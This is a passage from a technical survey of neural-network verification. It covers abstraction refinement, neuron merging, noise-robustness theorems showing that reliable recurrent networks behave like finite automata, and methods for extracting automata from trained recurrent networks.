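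Grouping states this way is easier for chips and programs than for neural networks, for two reasons. First, the program's own conditions can supply the initial groups. In one example, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program only tests whether x = y, x < y or y = 2. Pairs with the same test results can share a group, which reduces nine pairs to five groups. A vector of activations has no such list of tests. Second, the splitting has to end in a finite system, at the latest when every group has a single member, whereas a group of continuous states can be split forever.

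### Recurrent networks, one length at a time

Current verifiers for recurrent networks usually unroll the network, treating each time step as another layer and bounding the values from the first step to the last, so the bounds loosen with every step, as they do with every layer. These verifiers don't check for groups that map into each other.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) adds refinement to this approach. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits on the sign of one unit at one time step, as branch-and-bound does, and recomputes all later steps for both cases. Among units with a large estimated influence on the answer, it splits the earliest first, because tightening the bounds at an early step also tightens the bounds at all later steps.

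They tested this on networks that read small photographs in 8 to 32 pieces. For each of 50 images, they increased the allowed change in the input until plain bound propagation failed, and then tried refinement at that size:

| Network | Proofs recovered with 8 steps | With 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tanh units | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| 64 ReLU units | 32 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

The program makes a limited number of splits, and these remove a smaller share of the accumulated error in longer sequences. Even a successful proof covers only sequences of one length around one image.

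In the latch proof, no error carries over from one check to the next, because each check starts again from the whole group. But the proof works only if the network pulls its states back towards the middle of their groups. Lin and Hong's method doesn't need this, so it can prove something about networks that have no suitable groups.

### Merging neurons instead of states

Abstraction can also shrink the network itself by grouping neurons, which produces a narrower network that is easier to verify. Its hidden states remain continuous, so this alone doesn't produce a machine with few states.

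*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) considers ReLU networks with one output y and requirements of the form y ≤ c. The method builds a smaller network whose output is never below the original network's output for the same input. If the smaller network's output stays at or below c, so does the original's.

Not every pair of neurons can be merged safely. They first replace each neuron with up to four copies, so that all outgoing weights of a copy have the same sign, and raising its value either only raises y or only lowers it. Two copies of the same type in the same layer can then merge. For copies that raise y, the merged neuron gets the larger of the two weights from each neuron in the previous layer, and the sum of the two weights to each neuron in the next:

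$$\bar{w}_{\text{in}} = \max(w_{\text{in}}, w'_{\text{in}}), \qquad \bar{w}_{\text{out}} = w_{\text{out}} + w'_{\text{out}}$$

For copies that lower y, the minimum replaces the maximum. In one of their examples, two neurons with non-negative inputs become one:

$$8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) \;\le\; 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the original sum is 40 and the merged sum is 48. If y must stay below 50, both sums are within the limit. If the limit is 45, the merged sum exceeds it although the original does not. This is a false alarm, so the program splits the merged neuron again.

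Tests of the method used the verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks from the previous section, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the networks' advice, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On the queries that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 local robustness queries, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.03, but the number solved fell from 893 to 805.

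Merging did not always make the networks smaller. In the robustness tests, the final networks had about 104 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals. In the comparison on 90 queries, they had 385, more than the originals, because the initial copying can make a network four times as large. The best tools of 2025 solved the ACAS Xu benchmark so quickly that speed on it is no longer much of a reason to merge neurons.

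Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons without copying them first, and give the merged network intervals as weights. If n neurons merge, and the smallest and largest weights from them to the next group are $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, the new weight is the interval

$$[\,n\,w_{\min},\; n\,w_{\max}\,]$$

If two merged neurons have weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11 to the next group, the merged weight is the interval from the smallest to the largest, [7, 11], multiplied by the number of merged neurons, n = 2, which gives [14, 22]. Leaving out the factor n breaks the guarantee. In one counterexample, the original network outputs 2 but the merged one can only output 1, because it counts the contribution of one neuron instead of two.

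The solver found bounds for merged versions of an ACAS Xu network, but had not finished on the original. The bounds depended heavily on which neurons were merged. When these were chosen at random, the upper bound on the output could differ by a factor of 2 between merged networks of the same size.

The rule also depends on the activation function. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) shows that the rule fails for Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0. In the paper's example, one output of the original network is 1 and another is −0.5. The merged network computes both from a single hidden value and nonnegative weights, so it can't give them opposite signs. The paper also identifies which activation functions make merging sound and shows how to adapt the method for several that don't.

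### When similar behaviour is not enough

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on sample inputs and clusters neurons that give similar values. It keeps one neuron from each cluster and adds the outgoing weights of the others to its own. Removing 40 percent of the neurons this way from a classifier of handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 300 neurons reduced its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

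Proofs tolerated much less merging. On a network of the same shape, a verifier proved local robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. Ashok and colleagues then verified merged versions and transferred the proofs to the original by widening the bounds to allow for the differences between merged neurons:

| Neurons removed | Images with a transferred proof | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 of 200 | 36 |
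| 18.1% | 63 of 200 | 35 |
| 19.4% | 0 of 200 | 34 |

In the last case, the verifier proved the merged network robust on 196 images, but the allowance for merging was too large for any of those proofs to transfer to the original network.

A more basic problem is that the allowance uses the distance between merged neurons on the sample inputs, while robustness concerns all the inputs around them. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), and the only sample is x = 0. Both neurons output 0, so the measured distance is 0. If the first neuron represents both, the merged network outputs 2·ReLU(x). At x = 0.1 it gives 0.2, while the original gives 0.3, a difference that the allowance of 0 doesn't cover. A sound transfer needs a bound on the distance over the whole neighbourhood, for the same reason that a sound automaton needs more than one sampled transition per group.

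Ladner and Althoff's 2023 merging rule, built into the verifier CORA, meets this need. It computes a range for each neuron over all declared inputs, removes neurons with similar ranges, and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. If a removed neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and has an outgoing weight of 2, the next neuron receives an extra term between 0.8 and 1. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a 2025 paper, uses the same construction to prove which parts of an input are enough to determine a network's answer.

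The program that does the merging may contain errors. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a two-part proof that an independent program can check. One part shows that the merged network meets the requirement, and the other shows that it over-approximates the original. The paper gives the design for CORA and Marabou but no measurements yet. A finite-state abstraction of a language model would need the same two parts, and the second would consist of the containment checks for all its groups and inputs.

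## Must a reliable network behave like a finite machine?

The latch in the previous section keeps its bit despite small errors because the unit pulls its state back into one of two groups. In the 1990s, several theorists proved that a recurrent network must work like this if it is to be reliable on inputs of any length despite noise, meaning small random errors in its hidden state. If the same were true of language models, a verifier could count on finding near-discrete states in any reliable model.

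### Why noise forces states apart

In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states like the states of the minimal automaton, the smallest finite automaton that does the same job. By "robustly", Casey means that the computation stays correct even if noise up to some fixed size shifts the state, as Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) explain in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*. Each state of the automaton then has its own region of hidden states, and no two regions overlap.

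Suppose noise can change every entry of the hidden state by up to ε. After the network reads some text, its state can be anywhere in a box of width 2ε around the noise-free value, and a reliable network must give correct outputs from every point in that box. Now take two texts that put the minimal automaton in different states. There must be a continuation for which the correct answer depends on which text came first, because otherwise the two states could be merged to make a smaller automaton. The two boxes can't overlap, because a hidden state in both would have to produce both answers.

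Casey also drew the corollary, without assuming a finite-state task, that a noisy network with finitely many units can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Networks with exact arithmetic can do far more, because a single number between 0 and 1 can store a text of any length in its digits. With enough such storage, a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. But noise of 0.001 erases everything after about the third digit.

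The original proof of the corollary was wrong for two reasons, which Maass and Orponen identified in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. First, it assumed that a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, can contain only finitely many non-overlapping regions. But the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many non-overlapping intervals, such as [1/3, 1/2], [1/5, 1/4], [1/7, 1/6] and so on. Second, it reused part of the proof of an earlier theorem, where the language was assumed to be regular.

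Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, agreed that the proof was incorrect, restated the theorem in a more general form and derived the corollary from that. The box argument also shows why the corollary survives. The intervals in the counterexample get narrower and narrower, but the boxes all have the same width. If the n entries of the hidden state lie between −1 and 1 before the noise, all the boxes fit inside one of width 2 + 2ε, and comparing volumes gives

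$$\text{number of states} \;\le\; \left(\frac{2+2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{n} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

Noise makes the number of states finite, but that number can still be very large. With ε = 0.09, one unit has room for at most 12 states, and 20 units have room for almost 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum size. It can move any state anywhere, though large moves are rare, so no network with such noise can be right every time. Maass and Orponen prove in the 1998 journal version of their paper that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to finite automata. They require the network to be right only with a probability of at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0.

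The proof considers the probability distribution over hidden states after each text. It assumes that the noise is smooth, meaning that its probability density has no arbitrarily steep changes except at the borders between a fixed number of pieces of the state space. The distribution after any text is an average of such noise distributions, so it is just as smooth. A bounded space allows only finitely many such distributions that all differ noticeably from one another. If two texts lead to nearly the same distribution, their distributions stay close under any continuation, because the same noisy steps act on both. The network must therefore treat the two texts alike from then on. This divides all texts into finitely many groups, one for each state of an automaton.

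The proof gives an explicit bound on the number of states in terms of the dimension and diameter of the state space, the number of pieces, the highest density of the noise, and how smooth the noise is at a scale set by ρ. Noise that moves a state further can do less harm if it loses less information. Maass and Orponen give the example of noise that sends an activation x close to −x. It moves many values much further than noise that sends x to a random value near x, but it loses less information.

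If we divide the range of each of 20 units into ten parts, there are 10<sup>20</sup> cells. With only two possible densities per cell, there are 2 to the power of 10<sup>20</sup> distributions, a number with about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> digits. The automaton required for a given network may be much smaller than this number suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Maass and Orponen also prove a converse for noise of limited size, which is that for every regular language there is a noise level at which some recurrent network still recognises it without error. The converse fails for Gaussian noise, because Maass and Sontag show in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise can't even recognise the set of strings that begin with 0.

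At every step, there is at least a small probability c that the noise moves the state somewhere unrelated to where it was. After r steps, the earlier text can change the probability of acceptance by at most $(1-c)^r$. Once this is below 2ρ, only the last r symbols can affect the answer. If c is 1 percent and the network has to be right 90 percent of the time, r is 23. If c is one in a million, r is about 223,000. r can also be so large that the limit doesn't matter in practice, since with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.03, the latch has a chance below 10<sup>−46</sup> per step of losing its bit.

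### Weights that hold the states apart

Omlin and Giles showed in 1996 how to turn any finite automaton into a recurrent network that accepts exactly the same strings, whatever their length. Carrasco and colleagues use a very similar scheme that is easier to follow. It has one unit for each state of the automaton. The unit for the current state is close to 1 and all the others are close to 0. On each symbol, a connection of weight H leads from every state's unit to the unit of the state that follows it. A bias of −H/2 keeps a unit low unless a high unit drives it:

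$$x_i' = g\!\left(H s_i - \tfrac{H}{2}\right), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the sum of the old values of all units whose states lead to state i on the current symbol.

Because g never reaches exactly 0 or 1, every step passes a small error on to the next. Large weights stop these errors from building up. If a single unit with value x feeds the next one, the new value is g(H(x − 1/2)), which has slope H/4 at x = 1/2. With H = 3, a stored 1 falls to 0.82, then 0.72, then 0.66, and approaches 1/2, where it is indistinguishable from a stored 0. When H is above 4, the slope exceeds 1, so values above 1/2 settle at a stable high level and values below 1/2 at a stable low one.

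Larger automata need stronger weights because the low values can add up. If ten states lead to the same next state, ten slightly raised units feed into it. Carrasco and colleagues work out the worst case:

| Most states leading to one state on one symbol | Smallest H | Highest "low" value | Lowest "high" value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just above 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 0.042 | 0.983 |
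| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 | 0.997 |

No unit takes a value in the gap between the last two columns, so the groups stay separate forever. *Omlin and Giles (1996b)* (2002), a summary from the University of Alicante, reports that H in the original construction is always above 4 and grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of units. In Omlin and Giles's experiments with large random automata, the H needed hardly changed.

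### Kolen's two objections

Kolen argued in 1993 that researchers can extract a finite automaton from a network that doesn't work like one. One reason is chaos, as in the three-unit network from the first section, where a tiny ball of states spreads over the whole region the network visits. This network receives no input, so its outputs can differ only because the starting states do. Kolen found that the largest distance between the states grows exponentially until they fill the region. Halving the size of the starting ball therefore delays this spread by only a fixed number of steps.

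A simpler example in the same paper is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If the range is divided into thirds, A, B and C, then 0.1 and 0.2 are both in A, but the rule takes 0.1 to 0.2, still in A, and 0.2 to 0.4, in B. The rule is deterministic, yet a model built from the three thirds has to allow both transitions. The model is a valid over-approximation, but after two steps from any third it allows all three, so it can't prove anything about where a number ends up.

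Kolen's other objection is that the observer's choice of regions can change the apparent type of machine. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record alternates between runs of r and runs of l, and the two runs in each turn differ in length by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can be arbitrarily long. No finite automaton can check that such runs match, so the records form a context-free language, which requires more memory. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, three runs have to match, and the language becomes context-sensitive, which is a more complex class.

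This second objection matters less for verification than for claims about what a network really is. The specification fixes which outputs count, and the containment condition from the previous section tests any grouping, whoever chose it. Chaos is the more serious problem, because in a chaotic network there may be no useful grouping that passes the test. Kolen grants that this is harmless if engineers only want the automaton and throw the network away. A verifier can't throw the network away, because people will go on using it.

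### Are trained networks robust?

Casey's and Kolen's results are compatible because they start from different premises about noise. In Kolen's network, even the smallest error eventually changes the output, so the network isn't robust and Casey's theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether the theorem applies to a trained network depends on what the network learned.

Ordinary training often doesn't produce robustness. Carrasco and colleagues report that the clusters in trained networks tend to blur and eventually merge on strings longer than those in training. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learn context-free and context-sensitive languages, which no finite automaton can process. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) found that networks that theory predicted to be finite-state solved a task that needs more memory than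 a finite-state machine has. Adding a little noise to their activations seemed to prevent them from solving it.

Training with noise can also produce the structure that Casey's theorem describes. For one language, Oliva and Lago-Fernández found 8 clusters, some of which were equivalent. Merging the equivalent clusters left the 5 states of the language's minimal automaton, and merging also gave the minimal automaton on their other tasks. On the same language, an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gates, began to fail at strings of about 300,000 symbols, while the noise-trained networks handled strings of a million.

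The design of the network matters too. Many newer recurrent layers, including state space models and linear attention, use an update that is affine in the state: for a given input, it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector. This makes them fast to train. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that such layers can't correct the errors that matter. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the hidden states for two automaton states, and some sequence of inputs should return each to itself. Its combined effect is h ↦ Ah + b, so

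$$A c_1 + b = c_1, \quad A c_2 + b = c_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(c_1 - c_2) = c_1 - c_2$$

An error in the direction from one state to the other therefore stays the same size, and repeated errors in that direction add up. The tanh in the latch avoids this because it is flatter near the two stored values than between them.

Chung and colleagues trained 13 network designs to track the order of three objects as they are shuffled, using sequences of up to 60 steps. They then measured the greatest length at which each design was at least 90 percent accurate. Both designs with a nonlinear update reached 1,000 steps, the longest tested. Of the 11 affine designs, one reached 1,000 steps with two layers, and none of the others exceeded 400 steps. Networks typically failed when the average spread within a group of internal states had grown to about the distance between the two closest groups.

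### What carries over to transformers

The theorems of the 1990s are about networks that apply the same update to a fixed-size state indefinitely. A transformer with a bounded context doesn't fit this description because it adds new keys and values to its store at each token and leaves the old ones unchanged. An error in a stored vector therefore doesn't pass through the same update at every step. Chung and colleagues give a similar reason why their analysis doesn't apply to attention-based models.

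Even if the theorems did apply, they would add little. A language model with a bounded context is already equivalent to a finite-state machine, and the bound on the number of states is far too large to be useful. Suppose the 4,096 entries of a residual-stream vector lay between −1 and 1, and the model tolerated errors of up to 0.09 in each. The box argument would then allow about 10<sup>4,437</sup> states at a single position, a small improvement on the 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

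A transformer corrects some errors when it writes text. It turns its probabilities into a single token and reads that token back, so a small error in the probabilities has no effect on the text unless two tokens are nearly tied. This makes the text discrete, but the hidden states need not fall into groups.

The closest parallel to a transformer in this literature is a feedforward network that reads a fixed window of symbols. Maass and Sontag prove that such a network can be made reliable under Gaussian noise without adding units. They multiply all weights and thresholds by a large factor, which pushes every unit close to −1 or +1. Discrete internal values are therefore enough for reliability in a fixed window, but they aren't necessary. If each layer of a 12-layer network at most doubles the error it receives and adds an error of one millionth, the output is off by at most 4,095 millionths,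 or about 0.004. The network is reliable if an error of that size is too small to change which answer comes out ahead, even if its hidden states are spread out evenly with no groups.

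## What did automaton extraction from recurrent networks achieve?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract automata from trained recurrent networks by looking for regions of hidden states like those in Casey's theorem, one for each state of the automaton. Their usual test is a set of seven languages over two symbols that Tomita published in 1982. One contains all strings without three 0s in a row, and another contains all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An automaton needs at most five states to recognize any of the seven.

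Accuracy measures how often an extracted automaton classifies strings correctly, while fidelity is the share of tested strings on which it agrees with the network. Verification needs fidelity because a proof about the automaton has to carry over to the network, so the automaton must reproduce the network's mistakes too.

### Equal intervals

Besides building networks from automata, Omlin and Giles also extracted automata from networks, in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Their program divides the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. It starts at the initial hidden state, feeds the network each symbol in turn, and records the box in which the new state lands. The first hidden state to arrive in a box represents that box from then on. The search is breadth-first and stops when no symbol leads to a new box.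 The visited boxes become the states of an automaton, and a standard algorithm merges the equivalent ones.

Dividing the range of each of d units into q intervals gives q<sup>d</sup> boxes. The networks in the paper had 8 units, so three intervals per unit gave 6,561 boxes. With 100 units, three intervals give about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> boxes, and even two give about 10<sup>30</sup>. The search skips boxes that the network never enters, but a large network may enter very many.

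Different values of q can produce different automata. Omlin and Giles tried every q from 2 to 10 and chose the smallest automaton that classified all the training strings correctly. They tested this on a language with a ten-state automaton, using 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings each. The average error rates were:

| Test strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata that fit the training strings |
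|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| Random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automaton was far more accurate than the network it came from. This was a success for Omlin and Giles, who wanted to learn the language. But the automaton is not faithful enough to the network to be used for verifying it, because the two must disagree on more than 4 percent of the long strings. A correct proof that the automaton follows the rules of the language would miss nearly all of the network's errors.

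### Clustering the states a network visits

Most of the boxes are empty, so later methods use only hidden states that occur. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a typical version as a baseline. It runs the network on sample strings, collects the hidden state after every symbol, and groups these hidden states into k clusters with k-means, which places k centres so that the points lie close to their nearest centre. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. A majority vote among the cluster's hidden states decides whether the automaton state accepts, and another vote for each symbol decides which cluster comes next.

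With k = 20, the extraction recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages. On the seventh, it produced a single-state automaton that was right 57 percent of the time.

The number of clusters, k, no longer depends on the number of units, but someone has to choose it before knowing how many states the network uses. Majority voting also discards the less common transitions, so the automaton can't support a proof.

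### Training a network to cluster its own states

Clustering after training can fail because nothing in ordinary training rewards the network for forming clusters. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, therefore made clustering part of the network. Their design, DOLCE, treats each hidden state h as one of a few true states $c_1, \dots, c_T$ blurred by Gaussian noise. After every step it replaces h with an average of the true states, weighted by how probable each one is given h. If all the true states are equally common and equally blurred, the replacement is

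$$\bar h = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e^{-\lVert h-c_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert h-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

With one unit and true states at −1 and +1, this formula reduces to tanh(h/σ²). When σ² = 1/3, this is tanh(3h), the same update the latch used on "hold". DOLCE thus builds the pull towards stored values into the network, whereas in the latch it came from a large weight.

Training adjusts the positions of the true states along with the network's weights. The assumed noise σ shrinks as the error falls, so the averaging gradually becomes snapping to the nearest true state. Snapping from the start would not work with gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually leaves a snapped state where it was. Das and Mozer start with more true states than the task needs and add a penalty that eliminates the extras.

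The networks were trained on 50 to 150 strings per Tomita language, none longer than 10 symbols, and tested on 3,000 others. DOLCE made fewer mistakes than networks with no clustering, with clustering only after training, or with rigid rounding during training.

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a similar mechanism with modern networks. The network first computes a provisional state u in the usual way and compares it with k learned vectors, the centroids $s_1, \dots, s_k$. The new hidden state is their weighted average:

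$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{u\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u\cdot s_j/\tau}}$$

The lower the temperature τ, the more weight goes to a single centroid. Wang and Niepert prove that as τ approaches 0, a network with no other memory becomes equivalent to a deterministic finite automaton. In that limit, the hidden state is always one of the centroids, so running the network once for each pair of centroid and symbol gives the complete transition table. With 50 centroids and two symbols, that takes 100 runs and requires no sampling.

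Their experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard design whose hidden state is its only memory. They set τ = 1, at which the states are still mixtures, and extracted automata by keeping the most frequent transitions. On the five Tomita languages that an ordinary GRU had learned within an hour, they recovered the correct minimal automaton every time. The networks had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the automaton had states. This is good evidence that the trained networks were close to the limit, but the theorem applies only at the limit. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to deploy a version that picks a single centroid at each step and test whether it still works.

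An LSTM has a second memory vector, the cell state, which Wang and Niepert left continuous. They trained LSTMs to recognise balanced parentheses nested up to five deep and tested them on strings nested 20 deep. An ordinary LSTM made errors on 54 percent of these strings. A version with centroids and gates that could also read the cell state made errors on 2 percent. Its hidden state settled into two groups, accept and reject, while its cell state held the number of open parentheses. Anyone who looked only at the hidden state would see a two-state machine and miss the counter that drives it. The same mistake is possible with a transformer's residual stream.

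### Learning an automaton by querying the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start from the network's answers and use its hidden states only as a check. They rely on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from any source that can answer two kinds of query:

- Membership: does the language contain this string?
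- Equivalence: does this automaton accept exactly the language, and if not, on which string is it wrong?

L\* gives two strings the same state if every continuation tried so far gives the same answer for both. For parity, the network accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so they need different states. The string "aa" gets the same answers as the empty string, so it shares that state. When every symbol leads from every state to a known state, L\* builds an automaton. If a counterexample shows that the automaton and the network disagree on a string, it supplies a new continuation to try, and the process repeats.

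Membership queries are easy, since the program runs the network on the string. Nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second automaton. They build it from groups of hidden states, much as Omlin and Giles built theirs from boxes. All hidden states start in one group. The program explores both automata in parallel and looks for a group that corresponds to two different states of the L\* automaton.

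Suppose strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to such a group. Because the L\* automaton has no redundant states, it gives different answers on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ for some continuation $s$. The program runs the network on both extended strings. If the network's answer differs from the automaton's on either string, the program returns that string to L\* as a counterexample. Otherwise the network's answers for the two strings also differ, so the program trains a small classifier to split the group between the two hidden states.

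The program splits a group only when a concrete input shows that the group is too coarse, as in counterexample-guided refinement. Each split normally adds one group, however many units the network has. The first split instead cuts along ten dimensions at once, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a tiny automaton.

The method recovered each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on random languages with automata of up to ten states. For 36 of 54 such networks, the extraction finished with exactly the language the network had been trained on. They also tried equal intervals with q = 2 on some of the same networks, but that search never finished within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

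As a by-product, extraction found errors in networks that had classified all their training strings correctly. This was the most useful result for verification. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no errors. Another network, trained on balanced parentheses, made no errors on over 44,000 training strings, but extraction found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

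When a network has learned something messier than the intended language, the extracted automaton keeps growing until time runs out. After about three minutes on the email network, L\* had produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings.

Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two automata agree, the network may not match them. Both are based on a limited number of strings, and the grouped automaton takes its transitions from one hidden state per group, so it isn't an over-approximation of the network. In one experiment, the two agreed on a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

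A large alphabet is another obstacle. L\* tries every symbol from every state, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs 500,000 membership queries per continuation to learn an automaton of only ten states. The languages in these experiments had at most 38 symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of numbers.

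### Merging states, and what longer training does

Merrill and Tsilivis extract an automaton without equivalence queries. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix. They then merge two states if the network makes the same accept-or-reject decision at both and its hidden states there have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

Their networks had 100 tanh units. If every unit were exactly −1 or +1, two hidden states that differed in a single unit would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the rule would merge only identical states. Real units only approach these values, but Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the rule still works if the units are close enough.

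With 300 strings of 10 symbols, the method found the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in all five runs. For the seventh it did so in three of five runs, with an average fidelity of 99.6 percent.

Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction gets easier if training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes. All the networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. On the sixth Tomita language, however, extracting the right automaton took far fewer strings with a network trained for 20 passes than with one trained for two. For six of the seven languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall with further training, which suggests that redundant groups of hidden states were moving together. They suspect this happens because the weights keep growing, which pushes the tanh units towards −1 and +1. If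 so, training can make states more discrete without added noise or centroids, at least on languages this simple.

Closeness is still only indirect evidence that two hidden states behave alike. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks that track parity, instead treats two states as one when every input symbol sends both to the same vector. If the two states also give the same output, they will behave identically on all future inputs.

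### Checking a requirement while learning the automaton

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine L\* with a specification, which they write as an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. Their procedure has four steps:

1. L\* queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker, a program that decides such questions exactly for finite automata, looks for a string that the proposed automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
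3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the program reports a violation. If not, the string goes back to L\* as a correction.
4. If there is none, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the proposed automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L\*. If none turns up, the program reports that the requirement holds.

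A reported violation is certain, because the network has accepted a forbidden string. With the paper's settings, finding no violation gives only 99.95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.05 percent of strings, drawn at random from a chosen distribution, are violations. The method is therefore not sound in the sense used for verifiers. Testing random strings directly against the specification gives the same kind of guarantee, so the automaton is useful for finding violations but adds nothing to the guarantee when none are found.

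Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three approaches on 138 random specifications for 30 LSTMs, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violating string | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

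Extracting an accurate automaton before checking the property was the slowest method and found the fewest violations. The property-directed method often stops much earlier, and its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when an accurate automaton was extracted first. A rough automaton is enough to find inputs on which the network might fail, and running the network on those inputs shows whether it does.

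Random testing found genuine violations of 122 specifications. The property-directed method therefore missed at least 13 of them, either because it ran out of time or because it reported that the specification held.

An automaton can also help find more violations once one is known. In one case the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the letters "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted all of these strings. They found such a family of strings for 81 of the 109 violations.

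### Can a computer decide whether the automaton matches?

With an exact answer to the equivalence query, extraction would prove that the automaton matches the network. But Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units and unlimited precision gives every string the same probability as a given probabilistic automaton.

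The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. While the program runs, the network assigns probability 1/2 to the symbol "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string at each step. A one-state automaton assigns the same probabilities at every step. The network's probabilities change if the program halts, so the two are equivalent exactly when the program never halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

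The simulation needs unlimited precision because it stores the program's memory in the digits of the hidden values. On a real computer, comparing the network with the automaton is possible in principle but may take far too long. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that the comparison is EXP-hard when limited to strings up to a given length, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network, the size of the automaton and the number of digits in the length limit.

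Approximate comparison means deciding whether any string's probabilities under two models differ by more than c. This is decidable if each model's probabilities add up to 1 over all finite strings. An algorithm can compare the two probabilities string by string until the strings checked have a total probability of at least 1 − c under each model. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

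For language models this is a very weak form of agreement, because almost any particular page of text has a tiny probability. Two models that never assign any single text a probability above 1 percent would pass with c = 0.01, even if they wrote in different languages.

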